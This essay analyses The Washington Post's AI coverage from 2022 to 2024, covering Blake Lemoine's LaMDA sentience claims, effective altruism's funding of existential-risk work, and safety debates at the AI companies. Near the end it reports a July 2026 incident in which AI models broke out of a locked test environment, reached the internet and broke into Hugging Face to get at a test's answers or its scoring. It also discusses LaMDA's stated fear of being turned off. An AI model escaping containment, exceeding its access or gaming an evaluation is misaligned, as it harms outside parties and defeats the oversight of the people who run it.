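# The Washington Post's reporting on artificial intelligence, 2022–2024

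## Sentience: the 2022 story of Google's LaMDA chatbot

Between June 2022 and the end of 2024, reporters at The Washington Post, a daily newspaper based in Washington, D.C., covered artificial intelligence (AI) as it moved from the laboratories of a few companies into national politics. They wrote repeatedly about the sentience of AI systems, the risk that AI could destroy humanity, safety work inside the companies, and government regulation.

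Nitasha Tiku and Gerrit De Vynck covered Google, OpenAI and their rivals from The Post's technology desk in San Francisco. Cat Zakrzewski and Cristiano Lima reported on technology policy from Washington. Will Oremus wrote news analysis, and Pranshu Verma reported on how new technologies affected the people who used or worked beside them.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the Post in 2013 for $250 million. He remained Amazon's executive chairman throughout the period. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and in November 2024 it promised another $4 billion. These deals gave the paper's owner a financial interest in one of the AI companies his reporters covered.

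A report frames an issue by selecting and stressing parts of it, through words, sources and order, so that readers see it as one kind of problem rather than another. A reporter can tell the story of a suspended engineer as a scientific controversy, a case of self-deception or a labour dispute without changing any facts. Framing is easiest to see in the news voice, which is what an article states as fact in its own words rather than attributing to a source. Signed opinion pieces and the editorial board's editorials are a separate matter because a separate staff produces them.

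### The article of 11 June 2022

Tiku's "The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life" appeared on 11 June 2022, more than five months before the release of ChatGPT. The engineer was Blake Lemoine, 41, who worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation. The AI was LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a large language model used to run chatbots. Such models are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The journalist Max Read put LaMDA's training text at 1.56 trillion words, drawn from web forums, Wikipedia and other public pages. Google was cautious about releasing chatbots and kept LaMDA for internal use.

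In autumn 2021 Lemoine signed up to test whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful speech. He asked it about particular religions to check its answers for bias, according to an NPR report, Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022). He continued out of personal interest, and one day a reply described LaMDA as having a soul. In April 2022 he sent Google executives a memo entitled "Is LaMDA Sentient?", centred on an interview he and a collaborator had conducted with the program. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Jen Gennai, its head of Responsible Innovation, investigated his claim that LaMDA was sentient and dismissed it. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, told the Post that the company's review had found no support for the claim and "lots of evidence against it".

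Lemoine brought in a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he called unethical activities at Google. On Monday 6 June the company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Just before he lost access to his account, he emailed a 200-person mailing list on machine learning with the subject line "LaMDA is sentient". He asked his colleagues to look after the program while he was away, but Tiku reported that nobody replied.

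A Guardian report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Google engineer put on leave after saying AI chatbot has become sentient* (2022), placed Lemoine's suspension after the publication of the transcripts, but he posted them publicly only on 11 June, five days into his leave. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reported that Lemoine disputed the detail about the lawyer, maintaining that LaMDA had asked for an attorney and he had only introduced them.

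### Lemoine's argument and the replies to it

Lemoine was more guarded in his memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, than he later became. He wrote that nobody could yet answer the question definitively, and he asked colleagues to take it seriously. Sentience here means the capacity to have experiences, such as pleasure, pain or fear. He pointed to LaMDA's inventive use of language and its descriptions of feelings and of an inner life full of worry, memory and meditation. In the Post, he based his case on three premises.

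Lemoine told Tiku that his conversations with LaMDA had turned to rights and personhood while he was asking about religion. After the story ran, he wrote that LaMDA had been "incredibly consistent" for six months about what it wanted, including recognition as an employee of Google and not as its property, according to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims*. Google replied that such systems imitate exchanges found in millions of sentences and can riff on any fantastical topic. Gabriel added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had conversed with LaMDA, and that the company knew of no one else who had made such sweeping claims. That number is weak evidence, since few of those people are likely to have questioned LaMDA about its personhood for months. The point about imitation is stronger, because human writing is full of characters who demand to be treated as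 persons.

Lemoine also relied on LaMDA's stated fear of being turned off, which one reply in the transcript likened to death. A program that feared anything would be sentient by definition. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tiku that machines can now "mindlessly generate words" but people have not learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. She also objected to the field's vocabulary. A child learns a first language by connecting with caregivers, whereas a model "learns" by predicting the next word in a text or filling in words that engineers have removed. On her account, a model can produce a sentence about fear without feeling any, by drawing on similar sentences in earlier text. LaMDA had many such sentences to draw on. Read observed that there are probably thousands of stories in which a computer describes its awakening, and not many in which software denies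 being sentient.

The transcript is also poor evidence about any hidden feelings because LaMDA's text was unreliable about plain facts. It described things that had never happened to LaMDA, such as being in a classroom. Lemoine himself asked about this, and the reply was that LaMDA was trying to empathise. Elsewhere, the text listed time with friends and family among LaMDA's pleasures.

The remaining premise was Lemoine's own judgement. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told Tiku, and it did not matter to him whether the speaker had a brain made of meat or a billion lines of code. He said he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and then tried to run experiments to prove it. Margaret Mitchell, formerly a co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, read a shortened version of the memo and saw a computer program. She told Tiku that human minds are very good at constructing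 realities that a larger set of facts does not support. An earlier case supports her view. In the 1960s the MIT scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had his secretary try ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, and she quickly came to treat it as a confidant, which shows that the impression of talking to a person is not a reliable test of whether one is.

Lemoine's premise has some merit, though. People have no direct access to one another's experiences either, as Curtis and Savulescu acknowledge in *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?* But humans have similar bodies and lives, which support the inference from another person's words to their feelings, whereas LaMDA's words were the only evidence that it had any.

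### Tiku's own test

In early June Lemoine invited Tiku to try LaMDA. She asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It replied that it did not, and described itself as "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said that because she had never treated it like a person, it had assumed she wanted a robot. He then coached her on how to phrase her prompts, and on the second attempt the conversation was fluid.

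LaMDA became fluent but not especially clever. Lemoine had praised it as a research assistant with good ideas about unsolved problems in mathematics and physics, but when Tiku asked it for bold ideas on climate change, it suggested taking public transport, eating less meat, buying food in bulk and using reusable bags.

Lemoine began his best-known exchange very differently, telling LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient and asking whether that was true. LaMDA's reply began "Absolutely" and went on to affirm that it was a person. Both results follow from the way such a program works. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next words, given all the text so far, including the user's question. A question that presupposes sentience therefore makes the lines of a sentient machine a likely continuation. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022),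 a scholarly response to the affair, makes the same argument with an example from Google's paper on LaMDA, in which the program answered questions as Mount Everest after a suitable opening prompt. Google also told reporters that LaMDA tended to go along with leading questions.

The way the interview was produced added to the problem. Lemoine disclosed that he and his collaborator had assembled it from nine conversations over two days in March 2022. They had rearranged some exchanges and edited some of their own prompts, including the question that presupposed sentience, but had not changed the wording of LaMDA's replies. Partway through, Lemoine told the program that the conversation was meant to convince more engineers that LaMDA was a person, so it generated every later reply with that statement in its context.

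Lemoine's explanation of Tiku's result weakens his own case, because if LaMDA's text follows whatever the questioner seems to expect, it followed his expectations too. The science-fiction writer Peter Watts (2022), in *The Jovian Duck*, called this defence "almost heartbreakingly ironic".

Tiku's two attempts show that LaMDA's statements about itself depended on the prompt, although they were not a controlled experiment. Her question shaped the denial as much as Lemoine's shaped the affirmation, so neither answer is good evidence about whether LaMDA had experiences. Settling that question requires examining how the system works and applying a theory of consciousness to it.

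*Deanthropomorphising NLP* applies integrated information theory to LaMDA. The theory ties consciousness to how tightly the parts of a system affect one another. Within a single step, LaMDA's network passes signals in one direction only, with no loops, and each step passes only one more word to the next. According to the theory, such a system cannot be conscious. This conclusion depends on the theory, which many scientists dispute. The theory also implies that a perfect simulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer would not be conscious, so part of the argument has little to do with LaMDA in particular. Curtis and Savulescu instead draw on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he does not understand. They conclude that LaMDA "almost certainly" has no inner life, but that nothing in principle prevents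 some other machine from having one.

### Three questions in one story

Readers conflated three questions with different answers: whether LaMDA was sentient, whether people would believe it was, and whether Google was handling its internal critics well.

Tiku stated as fact, without citing a source, that models like LaMDA "rely on pattern recognition — not wit, candor or intent." The article attributes the claim of sentience to Lemoine throughout, starting with the word "thinks" in the headline. Tiku's verbs were less careful. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* divides descriptions of a model into neutral ones, ambiguous ones that are accurate but easy for a layperson to misread, and ones that plainly credit it with human abilities. By that division, "LaMDA said" is ambiguous. Researchers were hardly more careful. Of 81 conference abstracts from 2022 that dealt with language models, 32 used humanising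 terms.

The article focuses mostly on Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient. It opens with him at his laptop, typing a greeting to the chatbot, and describes his background at length. Tiku wrote that he "may have been predestined to believe in LaMDA", citing his childhood in a conservative Christian family on a Louisiana farm, his ordination as a mystic Christian priest, his time in the Army and his study of the occult. Because the passage explains his belief by his background, a reader could easily conclude that only an unusual man would make this mistake.

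Other parts of the article weigh against a purely biographical explanation, which may account for why Lemoine was first but not for why others followed. Mitchell spoke warmly of Lemoine's conscience. Agüera y Arcas, who had rejected Lemoine's claim, had just described in The Economist how he felt the ground shift under his feet as he talked to LaMDA. Tiku also cited a Google paper from January 2022, which warned that people might share personal thoughts with humanlike chatbots even when they knew that no human was there. Later scholarship has followed up this concern about the product. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) traces Lemoine's conviction to design choices such as conversational depth, memory within a session and replies that matched his emotional tone. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) uses the transcript as a case study in "epistemic drift", in which a user gradually comes to treat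 a program's output as a report of real inner states. Lemoine moved from asking LaMDA questions to promising to make sure others treated it well.

The Post gave the least attention to Google's treatment of its critics. Tiku reported Lemoine's suspension and mentioned in passing that Google had pushed out Mitchell and her co-lead, Timnit Gebru, over a paper on the harms of language models. The New York Times gave the conflict more attention, in a report that the Deccan Herald reprinted. The Post had used Lemoine's religion to explain his belief that LaMDA was sentient, but the Times also reported that he accused Google's human resources department of religious discrimination. He said that staff had repeatedly questioned his sanity and asked whether he had seen a psychiatrist. The day before his suspension, he had given documents about the alleged discrimination to a senator's office.

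### Reception and aftermath

Almost all AI researchers rejected Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson compared him to the dog that hears a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the claim "nonsense on stilts" and went further, writing that neither LaMDA nor similar models were "remotely intelligent". His judgement of their intelligence has held up less well than his view of sentience, because language models have since become far more capable, while the question of whether they feel anything remains unsettled.

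In the Fortune article *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, Kahn (2022) reported that researchers disagreed over who was to blame. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, had suggested in February 2022 that large neural networks "may be slightly conscious". Miles Brundage, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, called Lemoine's belief a wake-up call but did not think the company's statements had contributed to it. Bender replied sarcastically, implying that a company that claimed to be building human-level AI out of ever bigger language models bore some responsibility when people believed chatbots had minds.

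Kahn also argued that the story would have drawn less attention without Google's earlier dispute with Gebru and Mitchell. In 2020 the two had worked with Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and others on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The paper described language models as systems that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. It warned that they absorb racist and sexist language from their training text, that training them uses a great deal of energy, and that readers will see intent in fluent text where none exists. Google managers wanted the paper withdrawn or Google employees' names removed. Gebru set conditions for staying, and in December 2020 the company ended her employment, which Google describes as a resignation and she describes as a firing. Mitchell, who had backed her, lost her job in February 2021, and the paper was published that March.

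On 17 June 2022 the Post's opinion section published Gebru and Mitchell's response to Lemoine's claim, under the headline "We warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient. Now it's happening." Both work in AI ethics, the study of harms that AI already causes. The Post's reporters later treated AI ethicists as one faction in a wider dispute. In a passage that ZDNet's *Sentient?* quoted, Gebru and Mitchell wrote that Lemoine's claim proved them right to worry about the "seductiveness" of humanlike bots and about how the excitement could distract from the real problems of AI projects. They urged journalists to hold the companies to account instead of marvelling at their products. Vice took the same position and called sentience the latest fixation of some in Silicon Valley.

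This criticism only partly applies to Tiku's article. She quoted Mitchell at length and stated, without attributing the point to a source, that such models lack intent. Read, who did not believe LaMDA was sentient, called her story "careful and sensitive". The criticism applies better to the wider coverage, much of which repeated LaMDA's most striking lines and left out Tiku's test. Interest in sentience also doesn't have to displace work on bias. Mitchell told Tiku that both issues required enough openness about training data to trace a model's output back to its sources.

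Google fired Lemoine on 22 July 2022. He announced it that day while recording a podcast with Alex Kantrowitz, whose newsletter broke the news in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (2022). The company called his claims "wholly unfounded" and accused him of persistently violating its employment and data security policies, according to *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

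Scholars still reject the claim that LaMDA was sentient, but in 2025 and 2026 some researchers and companies were treating sentience in newer systems as an open question. In April 2025 Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its models, and in August it gave some versions of Claude the ability to end abusive conversations. The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned about the growing number of people who believe that chatbots are conscious, and argued that companies should not build systems that seem conscious.

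## Existential risk: the movement behind the warnings

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. An AI system would not have to be sentient to pose such a risk. In one well-known scenario, a very capable AI pursues a mundane goal, such as making paper clips, and destroys humanity in the process.

The Post sometimes conflated the risk of extinction from AI with the idea that AI might become sentient. In May 2023 Pranshu Verma reported that hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a warning about that risk. His article, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), described a fear that the technology "grows sentient and attempts to destroy humans", though the warning did not mention sentience.

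Between November 2022 and July 2023, Nitasha Tiku wrote three articles about people who took existential risk from AI seriously. She wrote far more about who these people were and who paid them than about whether they were right.

### Effective altruism and Sam Bankman-Fried

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. In its early years, these calculations led its members to favour cheap ways to save lives in poor countries, such as mosquito nets. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders, also encouraged students to take highly paid jobs and give their earnings away. One of those students was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became one of the movement's largest donors. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 amid allegations that he had misused customers' money,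 and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

*The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* (Tiku, 2022), published on 17 November, stated in the newspaper's own voice that Bankman-Fried's closeness to EA had "often helped deflect" the scrutiny that a newly rich executive in an unregulated industry might expect. Journalists had dwelt on his Toyota Corolla and his pledge to give billions away. A podcast host at 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, had laughed off the idea that the pledge was insincere. This is good evidence that EA organisations improved his reputation, but weaker evidence that they shielded him, because he also had celebrity endorsers and the backing of a large venture capital firm, and had made nearly $36 million in political donations.

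The article also traced the movement's interest in AI. EA's founders in Oxford had early ties to a Bay Area community around the online forum LessWrong, where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote. Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom feared that AI could quickly escape control once it became as smart as humans. Tiku thought their ideas might have remained an intellectual exercise without a few Silicon Valley tycoons.

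The largest of these funders was Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By Tiku's count, it had given $728.8 million to global health and development, $255.8 million to reduce risks from advanced AI and $234 million to grow the EA community. Global health had received nearly three times as much as AI, although Tiku's comparison of the AI figure with $4.9 million for air quality in South Asia makes AI look dominant. These totals are cumulative, so they don't show whether the movement's priorities were shifting, as she reported.

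Tiku's account of Bostrom was less reliable. She wrote that he considers an existential risk to be "anything that stands in the way of this utopia", meaning a distant future of space colonies and digital people. Bostrom's definition covers the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A war that killed everyone would therefore count even for someone with no interest in digital people, but a delay in colonizing space would not.

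The paraphrase matters because it makes fear of AI seem to depend on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), which is critical of the movement, describes longtermism as a concern with the far-future effects of our actions, including how they affect the probability of extinction. In her third article, Tiku instead attributed longtermism to "extreme practitioners" who put future people, possibly digital ones, above present suffering. Some longtermists hold views like that. But if AI might kill everyone within a few decades, concern for people already alive is reason enough to worry.

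### Four factions

The second article, which the Post published on 9 April 2023 and ITPro Today reprinted as *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023), divided the field into four factions. Tiku described AI safety as research to make AI systems obey their programmers' intentions and to stop a power-seeking AI from harming people to keep itself from being turned off. Many people in this faction had ties to EA. "AGI believers", such as the leaders of OpenAI and DeepMind, were excited about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as a human at most intellectual tasks. "Doomers", an informal and often disparaging name, had concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out human life. Their leading voice was Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AI ethicists, including Timnit Gebru, worried about bias, synthetic media and chatbots that sound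 deceptively human.

The scheme sorts some people by what they fear and others by what they are building, so one person can fit two categories. It classed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as an AGI believer, but seven weeks later he signed the warning about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on modern AI, fit even less well. They shared the doomers' fear but not their certainty, and Hinton attributed his change of mind to his experience with the latest models, not to the arguments of effective altruists.

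An essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, puts both scientists among the "doomsayers" and groups doomsayers with AI safety people. Tiku did warn that the subgroups were "fairly fluid". If two sensible schemes classify the best-known scientists in the debate differently, a person's label is weak evidence of what they believe.

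The guide also reported that Yudkowsky had called in Time magazine for "American airstrikes on foreign data centers if necessary". His article did propose airstrikes, but only on a data centre that broke an international ban on training powerful AI. Tiku mentioned the worldwide shutdown Yudkowsky wanted but not the international agreement, which made the proposal sound more like unilateral American aggression. Other critics exaggerated further. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported that some accused him of proposing nuclear strikes, which he denied.

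Tiku also cited a 2022 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely it was that human inability to control AI would end humanity. The median answer was 10 percent. She reported it while discussing the AI safety faction's influence, and added that AI Impacts had received support from four EA-affiliated organisations. This presented the figure more as a product of the movement than as evidence about the risk. It is some evidence, though only of opinion, since researchers who build AI systems have no proven skill at forecasting their effects over decades. The article omitted the number of respondents and the exact question, which readers need to judge the result.

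### The warnings of 2023 and the charge of distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that studies existential risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training new high-powered AI models. Elon Musk and Bengio signed it, and by May it had 27,000 signatures. Altman did not sign, and said it lacked "technical nuance". On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement that Verma reported on. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and 37 of Hassabis's colleagues.

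In *The debate over whether AI will destroy us is dividing Silicon Valley*, De Vynck described an argument among the people who build AI. Hinton, who had just left Google, now thought AI smarter than humans could arrive in five to 20 years, down from his earlier estimate of 30 to 100. Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab of the start-up Cohere, replied that far more active researchers were concerned with current risks than with existential ones. Engineers at large technology companies told De Vynck anonymously that an AI takeover was not a present worry.

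De Vynck attributed to "many researchers and engineers" the view that fears of killer AI "aren't rooted in good science". In his next sentence he stated without attribution that the fear distracts from "very real problems", which was the point in dispute. He also wrote that Blake Lemoine's views no longer seemed so out of place in the technology industry, but Lemoine had claimed that a chatbot had feelings, whereas Hinton was warning that people might lose control of AI.

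The critics who called the warnings a distraction were mostly AI ethicists. Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major answered the pause letter with their own, in which they warned against a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and asked people to focus on exploitation by the companies. Verma quoted Tim Wu, a former White House adviser, who objected to comparisons with nuclear weapons on similar grounds.

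Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Tiku that racist algorithms deserved a robust response, but that they and the larger danger had the same root in AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended. This answers part of the criticism, since unintended discrimination and loss of control may call for some of the same research. But when a company trains a model on artists' work without paying them, the model does what the company intended, so better control would not help the artists.

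Years of warnings about extinction have evidently not displaced the public's more immediate worries about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), which carries the Post's standard disclosure of its partnership with OpenAI, cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. The foundation found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Such warnings may do more to draw legislators' attention away from present harms, because legislators have less time.

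### Student groups at Stanford and elsewhere

Tiku's third article, "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse", appeared on 5 July 2023 and also ran in the Anchorage Daily News. It opens with Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had studied nuclear war and climate change. He taught a freshman class on human extinction with Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, and expected his students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. Some focused more on what Tiku, in her own voice, called "a purely hypothetical risk": that AI might match human intelligence and then wipe out humanity.

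The main figure is Gabriel Mukobi, a 23-year-old graduate who had once found the idea hard to believe. He came to it through Stanford's EA club and in 2022 helped found Stanford AI Alignment. His written plan was to recruit broadly and "funnel" the most promising students onwards. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion courses, and similar groups had formed on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe. Edwards objected that members developed their ideas on shared online forums, where comments replaced expert review. Gebru said the conversation had been "hijacked".

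Tiku reported that wealthy philanthropists were "recruiting an army of elite college students". She wrote that Open Philanthropy alone had put nearly half a billion dollars into a "pipeline of talent" that included think tanks, research funding, prize competitions and scholarships. It had given Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million to start a research initiative, and a new fellowship offered student leaders up to $80,000 a year.

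An employee of the foundation replied online that the half billion was its total spending on AI over eight years, and that the total was that high only if it included grants for EA and existential risk in general. The sums Tiku's first article gave for AI risk and for growing EA add up to $489.8 million, which helps to explain the figure. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, which counted only spending on harms from future AI, put the foundation's total at more than $330 million as late as October 2023.

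Less than 5 percent of the half billion, or under $25 million, had gone to student groups, courses and similar activities. The $80,000 was a prorated maximum for someone who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city, and most grants were far smaller. One American organiser typically had a budget of about $7,500 for food, books, software and an annual retreat. Tiku's figures were accurate, and the foundation thanked her for letting it comment before publication. But a reader who linked the half billion to the "army" of students would greatly overestimate what the students received.

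Effective altruists who discussed the article online disagreed about its tone. One found it "pretty supportive" and acceptable. Another objected to words such as "enthralled" and "theoretical", and to the phrase "dorm-room musings". The same reader also objected that Tiku had introduced a 2016 blog post by the foundation's Holden Karnofsky by mentioning that his wife and brother-in-law had co-founded Anthropic, which did not exist when he wrote the post.

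The article's ending supports the more favourable reading, and the headline's word "Fixated" fits it poorly. Luby seemed to find the students' arguments persuasive and said that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. Edwards still considered climate change the greater threat but now thought there should be room for AI safety. Stanford's computer science department was about to offer a class, taught by a postdoctoral fellow, on alignment, the work of making AI systems share human values.

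### Advisers in Washington

Politico, not the Post, published the best-known investigation of AI safety money in Congress. In June 2023 the Post had published a different story about influence, which Gulf News reprinted as *Why is US Congress racing to regulate AI*. It reported that lawmakers' lack of expertise had "provided an opening for corporate interests". In May Altman met legislators privately and at a dinner, and showed them that ChatGPT could write a speech for them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, taught legislators how the technology worked. The article does not mention effective altruism. It names Dewey Murdick, the director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), among the experts who briefed senators, but does not identify his centre's funders.

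Four months later, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy funded CSET almost entirely, with grants of $55 million and $42 million. The foundation was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Open Philanthropy (2022) recorded a grant of $2,869,940 for the first group of 15 fellows, who worked on biosecurity as well as AI.

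Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the fellows could help write laws that affected both. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the fellows' focus on catastrophe would lead to a licensing system that only large companies could afford. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that Congress might make only one serious attempt at AI legislation, so the choice of subject mattered.

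Levine replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare small ones. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs or assign them to offices. Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy welcomed candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks but said it expected no particular worldview.

The idea had reached the Senate's leadership. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reports that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a private forum in December 2023 by asking everyone present for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. The guests included Bengio, the chief executive of MIRI, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose co-founder Marc Andreessen was among the best-known critics of warnings about AI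 doom. Some guests were less alarmed than Schumer had expected.

### What the money can explain

Tiku's articles suggest why AI risk suddenly became prominent. Donors paid for research centres, fellowships and clubs. The people these recruited became a close community through reading groups, forums and shared offices, then took the idea into companies, universities and government.

Much of this is well supported, in part because the foundation described its strategy openly. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that working on the risk brought little money or status, and Open Philanthropy set out to change that. It is harder to determine how much of the later attention resulted from its funding, because ChatGPT appeared in the same period and alarmed people who had never received a grant. Mukobi himself found the warnings more convincing once he saw how fast AI was improving.

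None of this can settle whether AI might destroy humanity, because a foundation can pay people to study a real danger or an imaginary one. Levine made this point with pandemics, which Open Philanthropy funded work on before the coronavirus, when many people considered them theoretical. But if donors select people who already hold a belief and pay them to spread it, those people's agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

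The other side warrants the same skepticism. A small circle of EA donors had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI, according to a count by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt reported in Fortune (2025). By April 2026 political committees backed by Meta and OpenAI were spending heavily to limit regulation and calling their opponents doomers, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Moskovitz had moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The foundation had by then changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

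### "Purely hypothetical" after July 2026

Tiku's phrase was true in 2023 in the sense that no AI had come close to wiping out humanity. But her article listed nuclear winter among the "familiar threats" in the Stanford class, and nobody has lived through one of those either. It is more useful to ask how many of the steps towards a catastrophe have been observed.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a locked test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the open internet, then broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. In August METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be learning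 how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

The incident resembles the paper-clip scenario in one important way, because the agents needed no malice or feelings to harm an outside company while pursuing an ordinary goal. The incident also counts against Edwards's claim to Tiku that AI could not take over the computers needed to end humanity because there would be "too many humans in the loop" for 20 or 30 years. Three years later, according to the head of one watchdog group, an AI attacked a real company over a weekend with no human directing it.

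There is still a very large gap between the July attack and human extinction. The agents were taking a hacking test, and they used the skills it required on a target outside the test. They broke into one company and hurt nobody physically. To destroy humanity, an AI would also have to acquire a way to kill billions of people and keep control while governments and companies tried to stop it. The attack tested neither ability.

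## Safety inside the companies: ChatGPT, Altman's firing and GPT-4o

In the Post's coverage of the companies, "safety" referred to several concerns, including that AI might escape human control. In early 2023 the word mostly referred to chatbots that insult people or get facts wrong. By mid-2024 it also covered companies' tests of whether a new model would help someone build a biological weapon.

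The Post reported, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted, that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided work on AI risks among different teams. A long-standing division worked on concrete harms such as racial bias and misinformation. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to prevent existential risks from far more advanced AI, and in October it announced a Preparedness team to test new models for catastrophic dangers.

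### ChatGPT and the pressure on Google and Meta

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people used it in the first five days. On 27 January 2023 the Post reported that ChatGPT's success was pushing Google and Meta to move faster, "potentially sweeping safety concerns aside". The article drew on interviews with six current and former employees of the two companies, some of them anonymous. One said Meta employees had circulated memos asking for quicker approval of AI products. The Post also cited a New York Times report that Google had declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the article, under the title *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*.

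Those harms were mostly bias, false information and the bad publicity they cause, and the article does not mention human extinction. Its cautionary examples were Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users got it to suggest that Hitler was right, and Galactica, a Meta tool that summarised scientific research inaccurately and lasted three days.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that the company's chatbot, Blenderbot, had been boring. "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe," he said, citing how it changed the subject when users asked about religion. LeCun was treating safety as something that makes a product less interesting. But Blenderbot had made racist comments soon after its August 2022 release, so it wasn't especially safe even by this narrow standard.

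Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, instead attributed ChatGPT's lead to the two years OpenAI had spent collecting the public's ratings of its models' answers and training the models on them, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Companies use the same method to make chatbots both more helpful and less abusive, which suggests that LeCun's trade-off is not a general rule.

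Timnit Gebru doubted that safety had ever been the reason for Google's caution. She thought the company had been slow because it had no strong business reason to risk its reputation until ChatGPT threatened its core business. People who warned of harms had little power even before then. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she said of her time there.

The employees' accounts partly support her. They said a chatbot that gave one direct answer would take up valuable advertising space and could make Google liable for a harmful or plagiarised reply. A former researcher also raised a concern about accuracy, describing unease about presenting a single answer as authoritative when chatbots routinely make errors.

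Events soon supported the report's main claim. Ten days after the report, Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, with promotional material that included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope.

### The November account of Altman's firing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to build superhuman AI safely and keep it out of the hands of corporations and foreign adversaries. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which could take investors' money but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organisation and could fire the chief executive. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, and the independent directors held no shares.

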